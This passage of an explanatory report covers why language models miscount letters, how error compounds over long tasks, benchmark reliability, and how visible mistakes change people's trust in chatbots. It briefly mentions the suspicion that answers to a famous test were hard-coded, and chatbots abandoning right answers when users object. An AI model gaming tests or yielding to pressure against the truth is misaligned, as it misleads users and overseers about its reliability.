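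Unlike a stored answer, this instruction applied to any word, and numbering the letters gave Claude the reference points that written reasoning needs. But the instruction was part of the product, not the model, and it helped only if Claude recognised a counting question and followed it.

The line was gone from the instructions for the next generation, Claude 4. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) concludes that Anthropic had trained the new models to count step by step without being told. That is plausible, but the missing line alone doesn't prove it.

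On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X said that the chatbot could now count the r's in "strawberry", the best-known of these questions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s …’ test* (2026) reports that one user replied with a screenshot in which ChatGPT found one r in "cranberry". The TechRadar journalist tried the same word with GPT-5.5 and got two. The right answer is three, the same as for "strawberry".

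The announcement also said that ChatGPT could now solve the car wash problem, but it still recommended walking when the journalist tried it. TechRadar suspects that OpenAI had hard-coded answers to specific questions, but two wrong replies can't establish that. By 2026, many web pages said that "strawberry" has three r's, so a model could have learned the answer without any special effort by OpenAI. Either way, a right answer for "strawberry" would be poor evidence that ChatGPT could count letters in general.

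In August 2025, users of the newly released GPT-5 had found a similar error when it counted three b's in "blueberry" instead of two. The software that chose which model answered may have been part of the problem, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been broken. But the chat version of GPT-5 also often made the mistake when people used it without that software. In some replies, it spelled the word "blueberrby", with an extra b that matched its count.

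Ten models each answered the strawberry question 100 times that month, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash made any mistakes. Most of the ten also got "blueberry" right every time, including some that did not use a separate reasoning stage. Only particular models did worse on "blueberry" than on "strawberry", so the difference does not show that all chatbots had merely memorised the answer for "strawberry".

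### How to recognise a general repair

A model that has memorised an answer should do well on the famous question and worse on similar ones, while a model with a general repair should do about equally well on all questions of the same difficulty. "Cranberry" is a useful test, but it has three r's, like "strawberry", so a model that had learned to answer "three" for every berry would pass. Adding "blueberry", which has two r's, and the misspelled "strawberrry", which has four, would expose that habit.

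Larger tests need the same care. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) describes a letter-counting test that 14 of 16 models appeared to fail because they did no better than a guess based on clues such as the word's length. The test's designers had balanced the number of questions with each right answer, but length still gave away part of the answer, since a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word.

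The designers then chose words and letters so that length and repeated letters revealed much less about the answer. Guessing from the remaining clues was right 40% of the time. With three worked examples, 14 of the 16 models did better than that, the best by 26 percentage points. The first test had hidden an ability most of the models had. In a test of a patch, the same flaw could have the opposite effect, making a model that had learned to judge by length look as if it had learned to count.

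Random strings help too, because a model can't have memorised their letter counts. Larni and colleagues compared random strings with English words of the same length and found no clear difference in accuracy in 172 of 197 comparisons. The random strings were easier in 23 of the other 25. So when a model fails on random strings, their unfamiliarity usually isn't the reason. Success on them is weaker evidence, because tokenizers split random strings into shorter pieces that reveal more of the spelling. A convincing test would include both random strings and English words, ask each question several times before and after the change, and record whether the model used written reasoning or a tool.

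Training can improve a model's answers even on new words, as it did for Llama 3 in Xu and Ma's experiment. But a fix that works across many words for one skill may not help with a closely related skill. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* describes an attempt to fix the underlying problem by adding each word's spelling to the numbers that represent it at the network's input. The ordinary model counted two r's in "strawberry" and the modified one counted three, though this was a single question. In a larger test, the modified model was also better at naming the letter at a given position. But neither model could spell any word backwards, and both answered "wheat" when asked to reverse "wheat".

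## What does an easy mistake say about harder work?

When a chatbot miscounts the r's in "cranberry", the mistake does little harm by itself. It matters more if the chatbot is likely to make similar mistakes in a contract, a program or a set of accounts, and people disagree about whether that is likely.

One view is that miscounting letters is a narrow quirk that has little to do with a chatbot's other abilities. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) notes that people often dismiss such errors because hardly anyone needs a chatbot to count letters. The best evidence for this view is the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) credits to the mathematician Levent Alpöge working with Claude.

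On the other view, simple operations such as copying, counting and adding are parts of larger tasks, so a model that sometimes gets them wrong will also get the larger tasks wrong, and more often as the tasks grow.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has t steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent of each other, then:

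chance of success = pᵗ

A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with a chosen chance of success s:

H = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, the length rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. The formula gives some support to both views, because rare slips ruin long tasks, but an improvement too small to notice on a short test can let the model manage tasks ten times longer.

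The calculation assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

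Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn, but accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. The best of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answering without written reasoning, had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts. If its accuracy had been a steady 99%, that would not have happened until turn 69.

The model's accuracy could have dropped because the conversation grew longer or because the model had made earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right, so length alone hardly affected them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right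 number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying a wrong total forward does not explain the drop.

Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its earlier mistakes are still in the text it is working from. This may happen because models are trained to continue text, and a likely continuation of text full of mistakes is more mistakes.

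Written reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning on, their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers, and the software had also removed the reasoning from earlier turns. Telling models without this reasoning training to check their answers did not fully remove the effect, but deleting earlier turns from the conversation reduced it.

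The researchers then gave reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent and it never corrected them, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and the task is easier than most long work because numbers can be added in any order. Even so, GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model prone to silly mistakes can't do long tasks.

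### Checking and voting

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what happens when the second assumption fails and mistakes are corrected. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. If each line had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the proof would contain about 1,700 errors.

Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, so whoever is writing the proof can try again. Williams reports that independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on the finished proof and confirmed that every step was valid. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this kind of checking is much stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing. People must still confirm that the theorem written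 in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind.

The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what Claude can find, but weak evidence of how often it makes mistakes, because the checker would have caught them. Research also needs only one success, so ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's nine or so solutions to 87 open problems were impressive, but a payroll system with the same success rate would be useless.

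Where no exact checker exists, a system can have the model do each step several times and take the majority answer. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the system uses three attempts per step. If the errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong at most about three times in a million, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 37% to 99.7%.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used repeated sampling and voting on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The 20-disk version takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system got every one right. A few moves needed many more rounds of voting than the rest, which suggests the model tended to repeat the same mistake on them. Voting fails if the wrong answers outnumber the right ones.

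How much majority voting helps also depends on what each vote covers. Sinha and colleagues gained very little from it when each vote was on the answer to a whole list of additions. By the end of the list, a small error could already have spoiled most of the answers, whereas voting after each move stops an error before the next move depends on it.

Much everyday work falls between these cases. A program can check whether the figures in a report add up, but not whether a summary left out the most important paragraph.

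### Practical tasks that need exact characters

Hou and colleagues looked for direct evidence that chatbots' trouble with letters affects useful work. They built a test of 1,700 questions covering ten kinds of practical task that depend on exact characters but need little other reasoning. The tasks include converting DNA sequences, correcting wrongly scanned letters in text, reading maps made of symbols, and hiding the middle digits of phone and card numbers.

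These are some of the results, as percentages of exactly correct answers, except that the last row shows how often the columns of a table lined up:

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | o4-mini, low reasoning | o4-mini, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide digits in private numbers | 54 | 96 | 98 | 86 | 88 |
| Read a Sokoban game map | 79 | 99 | 98 | 74 | 89 |
| Find diagonal lines on a Gomoku board | 30 | 81 | 94 | 42 | 97 |
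| Encode and decode messages | 30 | 43 | 40 | 14 | 38 |
| Line up the columns of a table | 41 | 24 | 36 | 34 | 59 |

DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, scored 0.93 out of 1 at recognising which numbers to hide, but it produced exactly the right text only 54% of the time. For someone removing private data from documents, a digit hidden in the wrong place is a real failure, and it comes from the same kind of operation as finding a letter in a word.

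The reasoning models did far better on most tasks, often by writing out the characters one by one. On the Gomoku boards, GPT-5 wrote an average of 11,618 tokens, compared with 472 for the older GPT-4. Cutting o4-mini's reasoning from high to low reduced its score on diagonal lines from 97% to 42%. A company that lowers the reasoning setting to save money could introduce errors that its earlier tests had not found.

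More reasoning did not always help. DeepSeek-R1 lined up tables less often than DeepSeek-V3. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning did best on the DNA and protein tasks with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning and got worse with more.

The study shows that some useful tasks depend on exact characters. It is less convincing about the cause, because Hou and colleagues blame tokenization for many of the errors but did not compare the models with versions that receive text as single letters. Reading a Gomoku board also requires following lines in two dimensions, which might be hard for a model even if each square were its own token. Because the researchers chose tasks that need exact characters, the results don't show how common such tasks are. Ordinary software can do several of them perfectly, so a model with the right tool might not need to do them itself.

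### Does counting predict longer work?

Dai and Fan looked for a more general connection by comparing counting capacity, the length at which a model stops counting identical items correctly, with scores on 66 other tests.

The correlation was weak for several well-known tests. It was 0.24 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 0.31 with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. It was 0.60 with a test of graduate-level science, but the models' general ability explained that correlation. These results support the view that miscounting is a narrow weakness.

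The result for long tasks was different. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. More capable models tend to do better on everything, so Dai and Fan calculated a partial correlation, which compares two scores after removing what an overall measure of ability explains. The partial correlation between counting capacity and time horizon was 0.74. Searching 66 tests makes a chance match more likely, but this one remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

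The link between counting capacity and time horizon rests on only 24 models, though, and may not improve predictions. A formula based on overall ability explained 81% of the variation in time horizon among models from companies whose data had not been used to fit it. Adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. But when the researchers repeated the calculation on random resamples of the models, the average gain was 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 24-point loss to a 30-point gain.

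Counting capacity also correlated with how long models could keep track of objects that trade places, at 0.66 with reasoning off. The correlation fell to 0.31 without the five Anthropic models, so much of it may reflect differences between companies, such as how they train their models.

If counting and other long tasks used the same limited resource, doing both at once should make a model worse at counting. Dai and Fan tested this on two models. Claude Sonnet 5's counting capacity fell by a third when it also had to follow a chain of linked words. Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell by about a fifth when it also had to apply a rule to a grid, but the drop was not clearly larger than when it only had to copy an answer printed beside the grid. Several other combinations had no effect beyond that of the extra text.

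Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for completing long tasks. They also note that agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, can write notes as they go, so it is unclear why their ability to count silently should limit them. Comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5 would be a good test. Opus 5's counting capacity is less than a third of Opus 4.6's, so if counting limits performance on long tasks, Opus 5 should have trouble with tasks that Opus 4.6 can finish.

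### Errors left on elementary problems

Counting identical letters is an artificial task, so a sceptic could reasonably ask whether models still fail at ordinary easy questions. Standard tests can't settle this, because developers stop using them too early. Once models score 90 or 95%, people tend to assume that faulty questions cause the remaining errors, and researchers move on to harder tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that tests meant to stay difficult for years now become too easy within months.

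In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues checked the assumption by cleaning up 15 older tests. They gave the questions to several models and examined by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that had no clear answer, such as one about cows that first mentioned ten stalls and later twenty. They call the revised tests "platinum" benchmarks, on which a reliable model should score 100%.

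The suspicion about faulty questions was partly right. Faulty questions accounted for 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and 48% of those on GSM8K. But every model still made at least one mistake on the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions, although the best made only one or two. Most models made none on the simplest test, whose problems take a single operation.

The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so these scores don't describe current models. The cleaning method could also have missed a bad question if every model gave the answer in the key. The kinds of error are more interesting than their number, because some followed unexpected patterns.

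In one problem, a school has 67 classrooms with 66 students each, and each bus has 6 seats. How many buses does it need? The answer is 67 × 66 ÷ 6 = 737 exactly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked this out, then said that a fraction of a bus was impossible and rounded up to 738. Vendrow and colleagues wrote more problems of this type and found that the mistake was more common when the answer had few divisors. When the answer was a prime number, the model made the mistake 20% of the time.

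When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small named the first event more than 85% of the time. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly explained which event came first and then gave that event as its answer. Other models had no particular trouble with these questions.

### Accuracy, consistency and predictability

An accuracy score doesn't show how a model's errors are distributed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks. It might always succeed on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fail on the other 40. Or it might succeed on each task in three runs out of five. The average is the same, but in the first case the owner can find the 40 tasks the agent fails and give them to a person. In the second, any task can fail, so whether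 a customer gets a refund could depend on when they ask.

The researchers measure consistency by running each task several times:

consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The first agent scores 1 because p is always 1 or 0. The second scores 0.04 because p is always 0.6. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists one agent with a consistency of 0.80, mainly because it keeps failing, and an accuracy of 16.7%.

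Predictability means being able to tell in advance which answers to doubt. Calibration is only part of this, so Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, which is how often an agent is more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. In the tracker, the best discrimination score was 0.75, while the best calibration score was 0.93 out of 1.

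The researchers also tested whether agents coped with rewording and technical faults, and measured how serious their mistakes were. They ran 15 models on 165 general tasks, many involving web searches, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, but the combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. On the general tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

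Vendrow and colleagues, by contrast, found that more capable models were also more reliable. But the two studies use "reliable" differently. Vendrow and colleagues call a model reliable if it makes almost no mistakes on clear, easy questions, so they are measuring accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues try to measure the aspects of reliability that accuracy doesn't capture.

One objection to Rabanser and colleagues' approach is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They accept this for a model that never makes mistakes, since it would also be perfectly consistent, but current models are far from that on realistic tasks. The researchers' results come from only two tests, however, and each connected the model to its tools in one particular way.

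The customer-service tasks also provide some evidence that simple errors affect larger tasks. Agents broke the rules most often by charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of exact calculation. Some of these errors may not be arithmetic, since an agent could also charge the wrong amount because it misread the airline's policy. The newest models broke the rules much less often.

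### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

People's skills usually build on each other. Someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly count to ten, so a university doesn't test its mathematics students on counting. Employers likewise take a hard qualification as proof of easier skills.

A language model's mistake on an easy question doesn't show that it will fail at harder work, because models learn easy and hard skills together from text rather than the easy ones first. How well they learn each skill depends on things that hardly affect people, such as how often an example appears online or how the tokenizer splits a word. People would not find it harder to divide students among buses because the answer was prime, or lose count of a list because the separator had changed.

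Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) describes a workshop on this problem. Olawale Salaudeen, one of the organisers, said researchers too often attribute human traits to AI systems without a scientific basis. If "good at maths" is a single trait in people but several unrelated ones in a model, a high score on hard mathematics doesn't show that the model can compare 2.11 with 2.9, and failing that comparison doesn't show that it is bad at mathematics.

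An easy mistake is therefore most informative about harder work that contains the same operation, especially if the model does it unaided and nothing checks the result. Anyone who plans to rely on a model should test the work's simple operations directly, including cases that look too easy to need testing. Sato's zero-error horizon can serve as a warning here.

Such tests need many questions. If a model's true error rate is 1 in 1,000, it will answer 100 random questions without a mistake about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The questions also have to resemble the real work, because 3,000 sums whose answers have many divisors could miss a mistake that mostly affects primes.

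Rabanser and colleagues recommend running each task several times, rewording the instructions, and changing details such as date formats or the order of fields in a database. They also advise repeating the tests periodically, since the data and software around an agent change. The reasoning setting is also worth varying, given what happened to o4-mini.

How reliable a model has to be depends on whether someone checks its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to a programmer who reviews its code, but would be unacceptable if it issued refunds by itself.

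## How do such mistakes change people's trust?

People who use a chatbot have to decide which of its answers to accept, usually after seeing only a small sample of its work. A wrong answer to an easy question stands out because they can tell it is wrong. It may make them doubt the chatbot on harder questions, where they need more help, even though the mistake may be a poor guide to its accuracy on those questions.

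Psychologists found this effect before today's chatbots existed. In two experiments published in 2006, people searched for targets with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. On difficult trials, people whose aid had made errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more than people whose aid had failed only on difficult ones. The people who trusted the aid less also did worse overall, so losing trust hurt their performance.

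*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports a later experiment in which people rated their trust in an aid after each of 40 trials. On each trial, they tried to recognise an image, received the aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. A failure also seemed to reduce trust slightly more when the person had already found the right answer alone, but the evidence for this was marginal.

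### From one answer to other questions

Unlike those single-purpose aids, a chatbot does many jobs, so its users also have to judge what a mistake on one kind of question implies about its answers to others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed each person the model's answer to a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

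For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about the other. The researchers so trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used it to find more of them. BERT predicted that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's belief about the other question, compared with 32% for a right answer. Both figures are probably too high, because BERT learned largely from pairs chosen to change beliefs, but wrong answers also had the larger effect in the survey data.

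Vafa and colleagues also show how a better model can do worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may assume it can do all mathematics and give it basic calculus too. The second model will then make more mistakes than the first, if the first is used only for arithmetic.

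To measure how well people's expectations matched eight real models, they used this score:

score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α sets how heavily wrong answers count. GPT-4 had the best average score of the eight models with α = 1, but the worst with α = 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99% sure before relying on a model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

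The difference at α = 99 was tiny, however. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. Wrong answers make up nearly the whole score at that setting, so both results mean people would give the model roughly a 60% chance of being right on questions it was going to get wrong. These beliefs were also BERT's estimates, not people's own reports. The result is good evidence that a stronger model doesn't solve the problem, but weak evidence that a stronger model makes the problem worse.

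*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) followed 240 people as they used one simulated assistant for three tasks. Participants did not know that the assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

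Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates about 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers treat this as a mistake, since the tasks were unrelated and a rational user would start afresh. That standard seems too strict, because someone who doesn't know how an assistant's skills are related could reasonably carry over part of an impression. A more worrying result comes from *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), where people expected an AI's abilities to be closely related even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

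Biswas and colleagues also compared how people learned within each task with the amount of change that Bayes' rule prescribes:

change in belief = (result − belief) / (n + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n is the number of earlier observations that the person's starting belief is worth. If you start at 80% with n = 9, one wrong answer should lower your belief by 0.8/10, to 72%. Participants adjusted their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which in this example would leave them at 76%. They also carried their impressions from one task into others.

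### Judging a chatbot as if it were a person

To explain why mistakes on easy questions matter so much, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people expect an AI to find the same things hard as humans do, which they call human projection. One of their examples is an AI miscounting the r's in "strawberry", a mistake almost no person would make.

They tested the idea with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. The 911 participants who predicted its answers expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

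Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for another, hard problem. Surprising successes distorted their expectations more than surprising failures did. When ChatGPT failed an easy problem, their estimates fell about 5 percentage points more than when it failed a hard one, according to the fitted trend. When it solved a hard problem, their estimates rose about 13 points more than when it solved an easy one.

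In a longer experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should answer a problem. The researchers selected two sets of problems with these success rates:

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Problems hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. After 60 choices, each followed by the result, participants made a final decision for both sets. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% chose it for both sets and 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% chose it for both sets and 73% chose the best policy. Many people apparently inferred from the AI's success on hard problems that it was also better at easy ones. However, the groups were small, and the difference in how many people chose the best policy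 was barely statistically significant.

The two researchers also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. Some of these mistakes were understandable, like giving advice on where to install a car seat when asked which one to buy. Others were stranger, like recommending a brand of baby food. Parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless.

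After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the understandable ones. Fewer also went on to use Dewey, but the numbers were small, about 6 people compared with 15. Since parents rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, some of the people who didn't use it probably missed good advice. This is the closest evidence to the strawberry case, because the strangeness of a mistake affected people's choices even when the answers were equally useful.

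### An experiment that found no clear penalty

A newer experiment did not find the expected effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid real money to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

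Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In a follow-up analysis, failures on simple diagrams lowered bids more than failures on complex ones among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, but only after five failures.

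One reason may be that the failures followed a clear pattern. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI that fails in ways humans don't if they can see where it fails, much as they accept a calculator that can't hold a conversation. A chatbot's miscounts are harder to predict because they can depend on the particular word or how the question is laid out.

Bids may also have been too insensitive to the tool's failures to reveal a small difference between failures on easy tasks and failures on hard ones. If participants expected the tool to keep performing as they had seen, going from one failure to five should have lowered its value by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. When participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, failures on easy tasks lowered their ratings slightly more than failures on hard ones.

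### How length and wording raise confidence

Most answers are harder to check than a letter count, so people have to judge them partly by how they are written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice exam questions and trivia, and the models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

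People generally overestimated the models on the exam questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right answer higher about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78% of the time, but the explanations did not convey that information.

The researchers then varied the explanations. People were less confident when an answer began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at recognising wrong answers. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

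People might judge a chatbot's answers more accurately if its wording matched the model's internal probability. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for answers whose wording already matched that probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this effect from existing ratings and did not test a redesigned chatbot, and the benefit depends on the internal probabilities being informative. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) advises against presenting confident wording as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the specific task.

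Distrust alone did not help people who did not know the subject. When participants answered the exam questions themselves, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. On the questions where they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

### Before and after people learn of a mistake

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) measured trust before and after people learned whether a chatbot was right. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a conversation about plant care, a drug dose or a physics calculation. In the physics conversation, the chatbot calculated the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons. The right answer is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 metres per second squared, but in the wrong version the chatbot multiplied and got 8.

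Before learning whether the chatbot's answers were right, people rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones, at 3.63 versus 3.78 out of 5 across the three topics. Among participants who had seen an indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.42 points on a five-point scale once they learned an answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 once they learned it was right.

Trust fell further after replies marked as highly confident, perhaps because they had raised expectations. But once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of confidence or source indicator no longer had a clear effect on their trust. The eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the reply that was accurate. One thought it meant the chatbot had already checked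 its answer, which could discourage people from checking it themselves.

People's trust in chatbots seems to depend heavily on which mistakes they can see. They can catch a miscounted letter at once, but they may not be able to tell a wrong drug dose from a right one. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners making charts with ChatGPT, one participant called the charts clear and reported high trust, even though the charts had an average of 2.4 design flaws. Participants tended to react only when something visibly went wrong.

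*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that people who trusted a chatbot more did better when its answer was right but worse when it was wrong. Raising or lowering everyone's trust would therefore replace one kind of mistake with another.

Trust also depends on how a chatbot handles a mistake. In the experiment in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot called Drew made an error, and then either Drew, a web page or another chatbot corrected it. All three corrected people's beliefs equally well, but only Drew's correction preserved Drew's credibility. Participants took the admission as a sign of honesty. Such an admission is weaker evidence of accuracy, because chatbots sometimes also abandon right answers when a user objects.

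### What one wrong count is worth

Whether a user should lose trust after a wrong count depends on what the user wants the chatbot to do next. Suppose the next job is checking a contract. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the chatbot is bad at it:

odds after the miscount = odds before × (miscount rate of bad contract checkers ÷ miscount rate of good ones)

This example uses invented numbers. If bad human assistants miscount the letters in a word 5% of the time and good ones 0.1%, a single miscount multiplies the odds that an assistant is bad by 50, which raises the probability from 50% to 98%. If chatbots that are bad at contracts miscount 40% of the time and good ones 30%, the same mistake multiplies the odds by only 4/3, which raises the probability from 50% to 57%.

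Human projection means applying the first ratio to a chatbot. The true ratio for chatbots is unknown and will differ between jobs. It should be larger if the job involves counting, such as checking that a contract lists every required item. It may be close to 1 for work that has little to do with counting, since Dai and Fan found only weak correlations between counting capacity and several well-known tests.

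A user who sees a chatbot miscount once learns that it can get such questions wrong, and should check its next count or ask it to run a program. The user also learns that a confident tone doesn't guarantee a right answer, which is true of harder questions too. But the user can't tell from one mistake how often the chatbot miscounts.

### Trust in one task at a time

Some users already adjust their trust to the task. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a study of people correcting database queries, one participant used a language model "without doubt" for syntax questions after repeatedly seeing it do well on them. That experience is a sensible basis for trust because running a query usually reveals any syntax errors. But it is a poor reason to trust the model to select the right records, since a query can run without errors and still return the wrong ones.

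Biswas and colleagues propose building such experience into the product, with separate reliability indicators for different tasks and a running record such as "8/10 factual responses verified this session". Users would then see more clearly how much evidence they had and which task it concerned, which would address both problems in the experiment. Dreyfuss and Raux's results suggest that making chatbots seem less human could also help, because people would be less likely to assume that success on hard problems guarantees success on easy ones.

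A short record can still mislead. If the ten answers are a random sample and eight are right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Someone or something also has to check the answers, which is much easier for letter counts than for parenting advice.
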